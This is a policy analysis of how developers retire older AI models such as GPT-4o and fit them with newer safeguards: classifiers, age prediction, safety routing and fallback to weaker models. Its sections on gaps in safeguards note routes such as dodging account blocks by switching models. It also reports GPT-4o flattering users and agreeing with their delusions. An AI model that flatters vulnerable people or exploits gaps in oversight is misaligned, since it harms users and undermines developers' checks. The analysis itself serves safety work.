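Microsoft used GPT-4o as its example of an automatic upgrade. On 31 March 2026, Microsoft retired the May and August 2024 snapshots for Standard deployments, which process requests in a single region, and moved those customers to GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 had not been available as a Standard deployment anywhere before the switch, and Microsoft added it in all eight regions where those snapshots had been running. Customers could have tested GPT-5.1 through another kind of deployment, but those whose data had to stay in one region may have had no easy way to try it first.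 The two old snapshots continued in other kinds of deployment, and in June Microsoft still planned to run them until 1 October 2026, more than 28 months after OpenAI released the first.

It is unclear whether GPT-4o left Azure on that date. Core42, which resells access to other developers' models, still listed the November 2024 snapshot in its *Model Deprecations and Retirements* schedule in late November 2026, with a retirement date of 14 April 2027. Core42 says its schedule depends on its suppliers. It does not name its supplier for GPT-4o, but two details suggest Microsoft. Core42's dates for GPT-4o's transcription models match those in Microsoft's schedule, and it closed the November snapshot to new customers exactly 12 months after release, as Microsoft's rule requires. Microsoft may therefore have extended GPT-4o after June. But Core42's list of upcoming retirements still included models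 that were due to close in October, so it may not be a careful record. Customers can settle the question for their own deployments by querying Azure's API.

Resellers sometimes retire a model before its developer does. Core42 retired GPT-4o's August 2024 snapshot in January 2026, almost a year before OpenAI's retirement date, and recommended that customers use the November snapshot instead. In its June schedule, Microsoft set October 2026 as the retirement date for GPT-4o's main transcription model on Azure, four months before OpenAI's date.

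Azure's service for the United States government has a separate schedule. Microsoft recommended that government customers replace GPT-4o with GPT-4.1, while commercial customers were to move to GPT-5.1. The government service usually offers only one version of a model at a time, with a 30-day overlap when a new version arrives. Its customers therefore have fewer old versions to track but less time to test the next one.

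A recommended replacement can be close to retirement too. In June 2026, Microsoft suggested that users of GPT-4o mini move to GPT-4.1 mini, which it planned to retire 13 days after GPT-4o mini. OpenAI's November list similarly recommends that users of the March 2025 version of "gpt-4o-mini-transcribe" move to the December 2025 version, which will close 37 days later. Customers should check a replacement's closing date before testing it.

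Other companies handle the last stage differently. Anthropic doesn't move its API customers to the replacement it names. Claude models on Azure also have dates in Microsoft's schedule, which in June listed 19 October 2026 for four of them, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All four were previews, and Microsoft sometimes extends the dates for previews. Databricks, which sells access to models alongside its data services, uses "Legacy" for an earlier stage than Amazon does. According to Databricks' *AI models maintenance policy*, a legacy model remains available only to workspaces that used it in the 30 days before the announcement.

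Databricks' rule seems better for safety than leaving an old model open to everyone, because it stops new users from depending on the model while existing users prepare to leave. Microsoft's rule has a similar effect but lets existing customers build new things on the old model. Neither rule protects the people already using the model, so the operator still has to keep the filters working.

### Fine-tuned copies and dedicated capacity

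Fine-tuned copies can outlast the model they came from. After Microsoft retires a model, existing customers can still use their fine-tuned copies and, for some models, train new ones. But OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned copies along with the original, so copies of GPT-4o's August 2024 snapshot will stop working there on 14 January 2027.

In February 2026, a Microsoft employee invited new customers to start fine-tuning GPT-4o before the end of March so that they could keep doing so later (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). According to the post, hundreds of customers had already run trillions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) through fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. At the time, Microsoft planned to shut down these versions on 31 March 2027. It has since moved the date to 1 October 2027, more than eight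 months after OpenAI's own shutdown, and says existing customers will be able to train new versions until at least April 2027.

This means some versions of GPT-4o could be newer than OpenAI's decision to retire it. Each copy has its own weights, so OpenAI's tests from 2024 can't show how it behaves. Training on the customer's examples may have made it more or less cautious. An inventory should record each copy separately, with the snapshot it came from, the date of its training and the person responsible for testing it. If a customer trains a copy again, the new one needs its own entry.

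Dedicated capacity at OpenAI can keep a model running after its shutdown date, and this use is harder to see from outside. Reserved capacity on Azure, by contrast, guarantees a certain amount of processing but doesn't extend the model's life. Microsoft says it makes no exceptions to retirement dates for individual customers.

OpenAI's public list shows when the standard API will stop accepting requests for a model, so it wouldn't reveal a private arrangement of this kind. A customer that makes one should get an end date in the contract and agree with OpenAI on which filters it will maintain, who will retest the model, and what would end access early. The customer's users should also be able to find out that they are talking to a model OpenAI has withdrawn from everyone else.

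## Adding newer safeguards to an unchanged model

OpenAI's last recorded change to GPT-4o itself in ChatGPT was on 12 May 2025, when the company edited the model's instructions so that it would create images when asked. GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for another nine months, apart from a few days in August. During that time, OpenAI added parental controls and age estimation to ChatGPT and trained GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress. People who kept choosing GPT-4o could benefit from the new controls but not from the training.

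### Retraining the model or changing its instructions

Further training can fix a fault in the model itself. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, the fast version of GPT-5, to notice distress more accurately, calm the conversation and point people to crisis services. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the previous version of GPT-5 met the company's standard in 50% of more than 1,000 test conversations about emotional reliance, and the retrained version in 97%. OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to produce bad answers, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use.

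GPT-4o did not benefit from this. OpenAI could have retrained it too, and already had experience updating it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list six updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT between August 2024 and April 2025.

Retraining is expensive, though. More than 170 clinicians contributed to the research behind the October update, for example by writing ideal answers or rating the model's. Retraining can also introduce new faults. In June 2025, OpenAI updated o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, to improve the length of its answers, but withdrew the new version within a week because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. People had asked for GPT-4o back because of the way it talked, and training it to encourage less attachment might have removed what they wanted.

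Changing the system prompt, or standing instructions, is much cheaper and works with old models as well as new ones. OpenAI used such instructions to build ChatGPT's study mode, in which the chatbot questions students instead of simply answering them. Study mode worked with every model in ChatGPT when it launched in July 2025, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* warned of inconsistent behaviour and mistakes, and said the company planned to train the behaviour into its main models later.

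A safety instruction has the same weakness. An instruction to watch for delusions helps GPT-4o only if the model can recognise them and still follows the instruction after hours of conversation. Longer instructions also add a little to the cost, because the model has to process them with every message.

### Filtering what goes in and comes out

An operator can connect the same classifier to any model that works with text. If the classifier flags something, the product can block the answer, show a crisis line or use safety routing. This doesn't fix the flaw in the model itself. The classifier may also miss problems in an older model's answers if its developers tuned it on a newer model that writes differently, so the operator should test the classifier with the older model.

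False alarms are a major drawback of these safeguards. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of these messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million messages, it would catch 475 of the 500 real cases and wrongly flag 9,995 others, or about 21 false alarms for each real case it catches.

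Whether a false alarm is acceptable depends on what the product does next. Showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it does very little harm. Ending the conversation or alerting a relative does much more. The court order that Stephanie Gray is seeking over her son's death would require ChatGPT to do both in some circumstances.

The same classifier would raise fewer false alarms per real case in a group where more people are at risk. If 0.5% of messages showed these signs, it would raise only about two false alarms for each real case. If a developer suspects that an old model's remaining users are unusually vulnerable, it therefore has a reason to set a more sensitive filter for that model than for the whole product.

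Classifiers also cost money to run and can slow down responses. The running cost grows with the number of messages, so screening a little-used model should be cheap, although engineers still have to connect and test the classifier. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* doesn't report how long such delays last or how often the checks block requests by mistake.

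### Checking accounts and changing the product

A check on a person's account can apply whichever model they use. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a system that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from the user's stated age, the age of the account, the times of day the user is active and how their use changes over time. If the system predicts that the user is a minor, or the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT applies its teen settings, which reduce exposure to gore, dangerous viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and content that promotes extreme dieting.

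OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* acknowledges that the system can mistake an adult for a teenager but gives no error rate. The adult must then accept the restrictions or prove their age to Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie, an identity document or both. OpenAI says that it never receives the images and that Persona deletes them within seven days, but some people will still dislike having to do this to get back a product they were already using. *Building towards age prediction* (2025), in which OpenAI announced its plans, says that the company puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom where these conflict.

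Usage limits and interface changes are simpler because they don't require access to the weights, and engineers can apply them to every model at once. A product can set hours when a teenager can't log in, turn off the memory of earlier chats, remind people to take a break, or put a warning beside an old model's name. But these measures don't intervene in the conversation itself. If GPT-4o is agreeing with someone's delusion, it can keep agreeing after the person returns from a break.

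### What reached GPT-4o in ChatGPT

OpenAI's notes record no change to GPT-4o from August 2025 until the company announced the model's retirement on 29 January 2026, but a small adjustment could have gone unrecorded. In February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that on 10 January it had shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on its answers, and that it had cut one setting by accident. OpenAI is less likely to have retrained GPT-4o to handle distress without saying so, because it publicised the same work on GPT-5.

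Meanwhile, OpenAI added several protections to the product around GPT-4o. Break reminders began on 4 August, before the model's brief removal, and OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) says they went to all users. By late October, OpenAI had expanded access to crisis hotlines. It later added local helplines through a partner, ThroughLine.

Parental controls followed on 29 September, at first only on the web. Once a teenager aged 13 or older accepts a parent's invitation to link accounts, ChatGPT automatically reduces graphic content and viral challenges. The parent can also set quiet hours and turn off memory, voice or image generation. Parents can't read the chats, but OpenAI may alert them if its systems and trained reviewers detect signs of serious risk.

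The Family Online Safety Institute tested these controls in November 2025 with a simulated teenager's account. The institute found weaknesses in how ChatGPT established age, delays before settings took effect, and exposure to risky content, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

OpenAI introduced age prediction on 20 January 2026, 24 days before removing GPT-4o from the menu. It planned to bring the feature to the EU some weeks after the January launch, so few GPT-4o users there can have had it for long, if at all.

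OpenAI describes these protections as features of ChatGPT or its accounts and doesn't list the models they work with. GPT-4o's users very probably received them, but it is less clear how well the model followed the teen settings. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The company can train new models to follow such principles, but there is no record of it retraining GPT-4o, which would have needed extra instructions or filters instead.

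Parental controls and age prediction also do not protect vulnerable adults. Austin Gordon was 40 when he died in November 2025. Of the protections OpenAI had added by then, only the break reminders, crisis resources and safety routing were meant for adults like him.

Some product changes may have increased the risk. ChatGPT began managing its saved memories automatically in October 2025, and in January 2026 it became better at finding details from subscribers' old chats. OpenAI doesn't say which models used these features. If GPT-4o did, the unchanged model had more information about a user's life, which could make its answers more useful and the user's attachment stronger. The April 2025 update had also included changes to memory. A developer that leaves a model's weights unchanged still has to test how the rest of the product affects its behaviour.

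### Safety summaries

Most filters judge a single message or conversation, so they can miss the connection when a person talks about wanting to hurt someone on Monday and asks an innocent-looking question in a new chat on Thursday. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* described a protection for such cases in May 2026, three months after GPT-4o left ChatGPT.

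A separate model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note about the earlier warning signs. ChatGPT keeps the note for a limited time and uses it only if a later conversation raises a serious concern about suicide, self-harm or harm to others. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use this context, for example by refusing to give details that would seem harmless on their own.

In tests across several conversations, the rate of safe answers from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't publish the scores before and after, so readers can't tell how many answers were still unsafe. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations, which is good, but a false statement about someone could still affect a later chat. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the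 notes.

OpenAI says it tested the method on several models but names only GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default. It doesn't list the models that use the notes in the live product, so readers can't tell whether they include o3 and GPT-4.5, two older models that paying users could still select at the end of May. OpenAI could show these models the same notes without changing their weights, but they wouldn't have been trained to use them. OpenAI would therefore need to test whether the notes make an older model safer.

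### What API customers had to build

Most of these protections are part of ChatGPT, so a company that used GPT-4o through the API had to make its own. OpenAI calls parental controls and age prediction "product-level safeguards", and its *Under 18 API Guidance* tells developers to add safeguards if they serve minors.

| Protection | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | GPT-4o through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Break reminders | From 4 August 2025 | The app's maker builds them |
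| Crisis helplines | OpenAI had expanded access by late October 2025 | The app's maker adds them and keeps them current |
| Parental controls | From 29 September 2025 | The app's maker builds them |
| Age checks | Prediction from 20 January 2026, later in the EU | The app's maker chooses and runs a method |
| Notes about earlier conversations | GPT-4o left before OpenAI announced them | The app's maker would have to store and use its own |
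| Filter for harmful text | OpenAI decides what to run | OpenAI offers a free one; the app's maker connects it and decides what it should block |

OpenAI made some of this work easier after GPT-4o left ChatGPT. Since 4 June 2026, developers have been able to get moderation scores for a user's message and the model's answer in the same response, without making separate requests. OpenAI's changelog lists this feature under two ways of calling the API, not under particular models, so GPT-4o's remaining customers could presumably use it. On 23 June, the company added a dashboard that shows developers which of their users' requests OpenAI has blocked.

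OpenAI also advises developers to make users log in, limit the length of messages and answers, give people an easy way to report problems and have a person review outputs where possible. It suggests replacing free text with a menu, or newly generated answers with approved ones. Those restrictions suit a shop's customer service bot but would ruin a companion app, where people come for long, open conversations and where GPT-4o's flattery could do the most harm.

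A small developer is also unlikely to have anything like OpenAI's network of clinicians. OpenAI has published policies that define harmful content for teenagers, which developers can use with a classifier called gpt-oss-safeguard. The developer still has to run the classifier, decide what happens when it flags something, and check that it works with GPT-4o.

### Why less capable models may get fewer checks

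Developers often choose biological and hacking safeguards based on how much a model could help someone cause serious harm. OpenAI does this with its Preparedness Framework, which sorts models by dangerous capability. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, extra automated safeguards apply to API models it rates High or Critical for cybersecurity. It rates GPT-5.6 Cyber as High and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical. It rated GPT-4o low in 2024, so the rule as written doesn't cover that model.

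One reason not to add newer safeguards to an older model is that they can block legitimate requests. OpenAI acknowledges that its systems may flag legitimate security research, though it expects them to affect only a small share of traffic. A microbiologist's request can also look much like a dangerous one. If a model can't help much with an attack, filtering it burdens honest users and prevents little harm.

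GPT-6 Cyber might do much of the work for someone trying to break into a company's network, whereas GPT-4o did very badly in OpenAI's 2024 hacking tests. Using the heavier checks only for GPT-6 Cyber seems reasonable, as long as OpenAI rates GPT-4o again if a newer scaffold makes it much better at hacking.

The biology rules work less well. As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as highly capable in biology, but its API guide doesn't say whether an organisation that loses access to GPT-5 over high-risk requests also loses access to GPT-4o.

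OpenAI's wording leaves it unclear whether it blocks individual users from all its models or only from GPT-5. A safety identifier is a code that an app sends to distinguish one user from another. OpenAI says it blocks a serious violator's identifier from its models in general, but then describes errors only on that person's future requests to GPT-5. If the block covers only GPT-5, someone blocked for suspicious biology requests could still send them to GPT-4o.

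GPT-4o may be of little use to someone OpenAI has already flagged with high confidence. Still, the main argument for leaving it unfiltered was to spare honest users from false alarms, and that argument is weak for this person. Account blocks should cover every model, including those with lighter filters. OpenAI should also count suspicious requests to older models. Otherwise, a person could plan with GPT-4o and then switch to a stronger model with no suspicious requests on record.

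Blocks that reach this far need a good appeals process. The biology guide says that OpenAI can't currently unblock an individual identifier, which is severe if the classifier was wrong. Under the milder cybersecurity rules, a restriction lasts seven days and users can ask OpenAI to lift it sooner. However, when an app doesn't send separate identifiers, one user's behaviour can cause the whole organisation to lose access temporarily.

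GPT-4o may get some of these checks. OpenAI's help page says that ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and the API use additional checks for some biology and cybersecurity requests, and it doesn't limit them to certain models. A public list of the models each check covers would settle the question.

A model doesn't need expert knowledge of viruses or software to flatter someone, encourage their delusions or become their only companion, so a low capability rating is no reason to leave an older model without protections against these harms.

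### The EU's rule on missing updates

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes missing software updates a possible ground for compensation. It treats software as a product, and its preamble includes software used over the internet. Someone who suffers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, can claim against the manufacturer without proving negligence, but must show that the product was defective and caused the harm.

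Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that a product probably wasn't defective when they first supplied it. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect comes from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe, as long as the manufacturer could have supplied one. A company that hosts its own model would find it hard to argue that updates were beyond its control.

Under the directive, companies don't have to issue updates, and a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. GPT-5's safer answers alone therefore wouldn't make GPT-4o defective. A claimant would have to show that GPT-4o lacked the safety people were entitled to expect.

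The new rules apply to products that companies place on the EU market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive, which has no equivalent rule on missing updates. At first sight, GPT-4o falls under the old law because it has been in the API since 2024. OpenAI plans to shut down the last text snapshots in the API five weeks after the new rules begin. It is less clear which law would cover copies that customers fine-tune on Azure in 2027, because each might count as a new product. It is also unclear whether OpenAI, Microsoft or the customer would be the manufacturer.

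No court has yet applied the directive's new rules to a hosted model. Judges may have to decide whether a company places a hosted model on the market only once, at launch, or again each time it offers the model to new customers. The preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, so a company might argue that a chatbot's harmful answer is information and not a fault in its software.

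It is also unclear how the law would treat a company that improves an old model's protections. Under the preamble, a product that its manufacturer has substantially modified counts as newly supplied from the date of the change. Retraining might well count as a substantial modification, but a new filter around the same weights is harder to classify. If courts decided that filters count too, adding one to an old model could bring the model under the stricter law, and the developer might be tempted not to add it.

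## Sending risky messages to a different model

Safety routing sends a flagged message to a different model from the one the user chose. The older model keeps the same weights but no longer answers some of the messages it is likely to handle badly. OpenAI began testing this in ChatGPT in September 2025, so GPT-5 wrote some of the answers that GPT-4o's users received during GPT-4o's last months there.

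Developers also route messages in the opposite direction. If someone asks a powerful new model for help with hacking or risky biology, an older, less capable model may answer instead.

### From one model to another

Suppose a man chooses GPT-4o and, after an hour of chatting, writes that his neighbours are putting thoughts into his head. Before GPT-4o can answer, a classifier checks for signs of distress. OpenAI says its router considers the context of the conversation, but the company hasn't published which signals the router uses or how strong they must be.

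The software then chooses which model will answer. Under a rule that OpenAI announced on 3 October 2025, a flagged message goes to GPT-5 Instant if the user has selected GPT-5 Auto or any model that isn't a reasoning model. A reasoning model works through a problem before answering. GPT-4o isn't one, so the man's message goes to GPT-5 Instant.

GPT-5 Instant also needs the earlier conversation. A language model retains nothing between messages, so the software normally resends the conversation each time. At a handover, it can send the new model the same text, including both the man's messages and GPT-4o's replies. OpenAI hasn't explained how much of the conversation it passes on, or whether it also passes on the user's saved memories.

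GPT-5's answer appears in the same chat. When the man writes again, the classifier runs again, and if it finds nothing worrying, GPT-4o answers. The conversation GPT-4o reads now includes GPT-5's reply.

### How OpenAI introduced safety routing

OpenAI had launched GPT-5 with a router meant to choose between a fast model and a reasoning model. According to the *GPT-5 System Card*, the router considers the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools an answer needs and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trains it on signals that include when users switch models and which answers they prefer. These signals are sensible for deciding how long a model should think, but much less suitable for routing someone in a crisis, who may prefer the model that agrees with them. OpenAI doesn't say whether it also used these signals for safety routing.

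On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5 Thinking, "regardless of which model a person first selected". The company said its tests showed that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate. It trains them with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.

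By late September, GPT-4o's users were complaining that their answers had changed. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced on 28 September. He explained that OpenAI had started testing a safety routing system that could switch mid-chat to a reasoning model or to a GPT-5 model designed to take extra care. The system routed one message at a time, and any switch was temporary.

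Turley described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which covers far more than acute distress. The German technology site heise pointed out in *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* that it was unclear how sensitive a topic had to be before ChatGPT switched models.

On 3 October, OpenAI began sending risky messages to a version of GPT-5 Instant that it had retrained to respond better to distress. OpenAI said this version now matched GPT-5 Thinking on such questions and could answer sooner. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes the same arrangement. On 27 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

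Much less is known about safety routing in 2026. On 13 February, OpenAI removed both GPT-4o and GPT-5 Instant from ChatGPT, so any router still running had to send flagged messages to a different model. Paying users could still choose GPT-4.5 until late June and o3 until late August. But OpenAI did not name a new model for flagged messages or announce an end to safety routing in the release notes it published up to August 2026.

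In November 2025, OpenAI said that GPT-5.1 Auto would continue to route each query to the most suitable model, but it was describing its general router. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, covers automated detection, human review and account bans but doesn't mention sending conversations to a different model. Neither does the company's May post about recognising context. OpenAI may have needed safety routing less once it had trained its default models for these conversations, or it may have kept the system running without writing about it.

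### How much routing could help

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT users show signs of serious trouble. The categories overlap because one message can show signs of more than one problem.

| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages | Messages in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 100 |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 500 |
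| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 300 |

For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also counts implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI warns that these conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change considerably. With a reported 800 million weekly users, 0.07% would be 560,000 people.

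In a million messages, about 100 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the classifier recognised 90% of these and wrongly flagged 0.1% of all other messages, it would catch 90 and miss ten. It would also reroute about 1,000 messages without such signs, so only about one rerouted message in twelve would show them. Both rates are illustrative, because OpenAI has published neither for its router.

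The benefit depends on how much better the new model's answers are. Clinicians who reviewed difficult mental health conversations for OpenAI found 39% fewer undesired answers from the October version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. If this improvement also applies to the 90 messages the classifier caught, and GPT-4o would have failed equally often on caught and missed messages, routing would cut undesired answers by 90% of 39%, or about 35%. If GPT-4o would have given undesired answers to 50 of the 100 messages, about 32 would remain.

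Assuming that failures are spread evenly probably overstates the benefit of routing, because messages with only indirect signs of psychosis are hard both for a classifier to recognise and for a chatbot to answer well. If GPT-4o would have given 20 bad answers, ten of them to the ten messages the classifier missed, routing would still leave about 16, a cut of only 20%.

Better detection would also have a limited benefit, because with this destination model even a perfect classifier could cut undesired answers by at most 39%, four percentage points above the original estimate. If a better destination model gave 60% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, the original classifier would cut undesired answers by 54%. Once a router finds most of the risky messages, its developer can gain more by improving the model that answers them.

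A false alarm does less harm when it sends a message to another model than when it ends the conversation, because the person still gets an answer. These errors probably fall mostly on people who talk to a chatbot about their feelings. Few people would notice if one message in a thousand were misrouted and the errors were spread evenly, but someone who sends 40 messages a day and has 5% of them wrongly flagged would get two answers a day from a model they didn't choose.

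### Where routing can fail

A router can only redirect a risky message if it detects the danger, and like other filters, it can miss danger that builds up gradually. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that new training and other updates had improved the rate of safe answers in difficult long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm, and by 16% for harm to others. These tests measured the chatbot's answers, not the router's decisions, but such a large gain as late as 2026 suggests that OpenAI's earlier systems had often missed gradual danger.

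The handover can also go wrong. If the software passes on only recent messages, GPT-5 may not receive the ones from days ago in which the man began talking about his neighbours. If it passes on everything, GPT-5 has to respond to a long conversation in which GPT-4o may have agreed with him throughout. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on long conversations about self-harm and suicide, but doesn't say whether another model wrote the earlier answers in any of them.

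Switching back after one message is also risky. The man may calm down and ask an ordinary-sounding question that depends on his delusion, and the router could then return him to GPT-4o while he is still in danger. Keeping the whole conversation on GPT-5 would reduce this risk, but one false alarm would then change the user's model for much longer. The longer switch seems justified for someone with signs of psychosis.

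The new model may be poor at the task. OpenAI reported that the August version of GPT-5 Instant scored 0.273 out of 1 on its test of difficult mental health conversations, compared with 0.926 for the October version. Sending a message to the August version just because it was newer than GPT-4o would have been a mistake. Turley didn't say which version of GPT-5 OpenAI was using in the September tests, so it is unclear how good that model was.

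Some of the conversations in the lawsuit Austin Gordon's mother filed over his death took place in October 2025, after OpenAI had begun safety routing. If the complaint is accurate, the system may have missed his messages, the model it sent them to may have answered badly, or the feature may not have reached his account. OpenAI's internal records could show which model wrote each answer.

Like most of OpenAI's newer protections for people in distress, safety routing is a feature of ChatGPT, so the maker of a companion app that uses GPT-4o through the API has to build its own router. The router needs a classifier that can recognise delusions as well as self-harm, and the maker has to test whether the second model can take over the conversation safely. A maker that chose GPT-4o for its warmth has little commercial reason to do this work.

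### The dispute over disclosure and choice

Many paying ChatGPT users were angry when they found out about the router. They objected that OpenAI let them select a model and then sometimes used another without notifying them. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that users couldn't turn the feature off and couldn't easily tell when a switch had happened. One user wrote: "Adults deserve to choose the model that fits their workflow, context, and risk tolerance."

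Some users also thought the router was far too sensitive. Lex (2025) examined 48 exchanges in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* and claimed that the system had rerouted harmless expressions of affection and questions about the chatbot's persona. The destination appeared in the exchanges' technical data as "gpt-5-chat-safety", a model that OpenAI had not described publicly. Lex argued that the undisclosed switching might break Australian consumer law.

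This is weak evidence about how often the router made mistakes. Lex was a user with a complaint, the exchanges involved a persona with its own name, and the selected model was GPT-5 Auto, not GPT-4o. The Decoder reported that other users had found similar results, but those reports don't measure the error rate either. Still, a system for "sensitive and emotional topics" could well have flagged friendly messages, and OpenAI published no figures showing whether or how often it did.

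In the post that Willison reproduced, Turley replied that OpenAI already routed messages that needed more thought and was doing something similar for sensitive ones. He said the aim was always to give answers that followed the company's Model Spec, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if a user asked. He noted that OpenAI had mentioned the plan in a blog post almost four weeks earlier.

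The users had the better argument about disclosure. Readers of a blog post announcement can't tell from it which model wrote a particular answer, and people won't ask unless they suspect a switch. Asking might not reveal which model wrote the previous answer either, because the next message may go to a different one. A small label under each answer would solve the problem, and it could name the model without telling a distressed person that a classifier had flagged them.

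Labels would also help anyone who studies the older model. A conversation from October 2025 may contain answers from GPT-5 even if the user selected GPT-4o throughout. Without a record of each switch, a researcher or a court could blame GPT-4o for a harmful answer, or credit it with a safe one, that another model wrote.

The argument about choice is harder to settle. If the real error rates were close to those in the example above, most flagged messages would be false alarms, and adults may reasonably resent a company that decides they are too fragile for a product they pay for. Nield compared routing to watching television with the parental controls locked on. But an off switch would probably appeal most to the people most attached to GPT-4o, and a person in the middle of a delusion is badly placed to judge the risk. OpenAI could let adults turn off routing for merely emotional topics and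 keep it for signs of psychosis or suicidal intent, but it would need a classifier that could reliably tell these apart.

### When an older model answers instead

In the reverse arrangement, a developer sends a risky request to an older model because it is less capable. For a request to break into a computer, the safer choice may be a model that isn't very good at hacking. GPT-5, by contrast, is the safer choice for a user with delusions because OpenAI trained it to respond better.

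With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic let users decide whether to switch models. The model launched with filters meant to stop it from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* says that users whose messages are blocked by the filters can continue with Claude Sonnet 4, the previous version. Anthropic called Sonnet 4 a lower-risk model in its launch post, as quoted by CyberScoop. It acknowledged that the filters sometimes flagged normal content, although it had cut such errors by a factor of ten since first describing the system.

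OpenAI made the switch automatic for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026 and the first it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that classifiers look for suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking. Some checks initially applied to a whole account, so a programmer could lose access to the newer model until they verified their identity. OpenAI planned to replace most of these with checks on individual requests.

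Anthropic then built automatic fallback into several of its 2026 models. The table shows the arrangements on the companies' own help pages.

| Newer model | Flagged subject | Older model that answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Claude Sonnet 4, if the user switches |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Suspicious cybersecurity activity | GPT-5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Offensive hacking | Claude Opus 4.8 |
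| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Biology and chemistry | Claude Opus 5; Opus 4.8 at Fable 5's launch |
| Claude Opus 5 | Offensive hacking | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Offensive hacking | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Risky biology, and some work on building advanced language models | Claude Opus 5 |

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that requests flagged by its classifiers would go to Opus 4.8 instead, and that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company had made the classifiers cautious so that it could release the model sooner, and it admitted that they would catch some harmless requests. It argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 was much better for the user than a refusal.

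When a message goes to a different model, Anthropic's apps show a notice and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers also check files, web results and saved memories, so a user can trigger a switch without typing anything suspicious. Without a notice, that user would be unlikely to work out what had happened.

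Two days after the launch, Anthropic apologised for hidden restrictions on some requests about developing advanced language models, WinBuzzer (2026) reported. "We made the wrong trade-off," the company said, and it promised that these requests would also visibly go to Opus 4.8. ChatGPT's users had made much the same complaint nine months earlier.

If users turn off Anthropic's automatic switching, the conversation pauses when the classifier flags a message. The newer model still won't answer it, but users can edit it or send it to a less capable model themselves. This is reasonable for a programmer with a security question, but it would be bad for someone in distress, because a pause could leave them without a reply.

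### Fallback through the API

Anthropic's API switches models only if the app's developer asks it to. Bricken, Murag and Grace explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (2026) that the developer has to include the fallback setting in every request. If one part of the app leaves it out, a flagged request from that part gets a refusal.

With the setting on, the API retries the blocked request with Opus 4.8 and sends later messages in that conversation directly to Opus 4.8. If a classifier stops Fable 5 halfway through an answer, Opus 4.8 continues from where it stopped. The record of each response shows which model produced it, but the app's users won't see this unless its developer displays it. Bricken and colleagues also warn customers not to base their statistics on the model they requested. Customers who did so could count Opus 4.8's mistakes as Fable 5's and miss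 a problem in the older model.

OpenAI's API instead returns an error while OpenAI restricts a customer's access to its cybersecurity models, and the company's guide describes no automatic switch to an older model. This avoids passing risky requests to an older model, but an honest customer's requests also go unanswered until access returns.

### What a fallback model needs

A model that receives flagged requests needs strong safeguards of its own. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* states that Opus 4.8 has separate safety systems and may block the request again. But older models often have weaker protections. One of Anthropic's outside testers found that Fable 5 had stronger safeguards against harmful hacking requests than Opus 4.8, and Anthropic noted that the earlier Opus 4.6 had no filter that blocked such requests. Rerouting therefore depends heavily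 on the older model being unable to help much with harmful requests.

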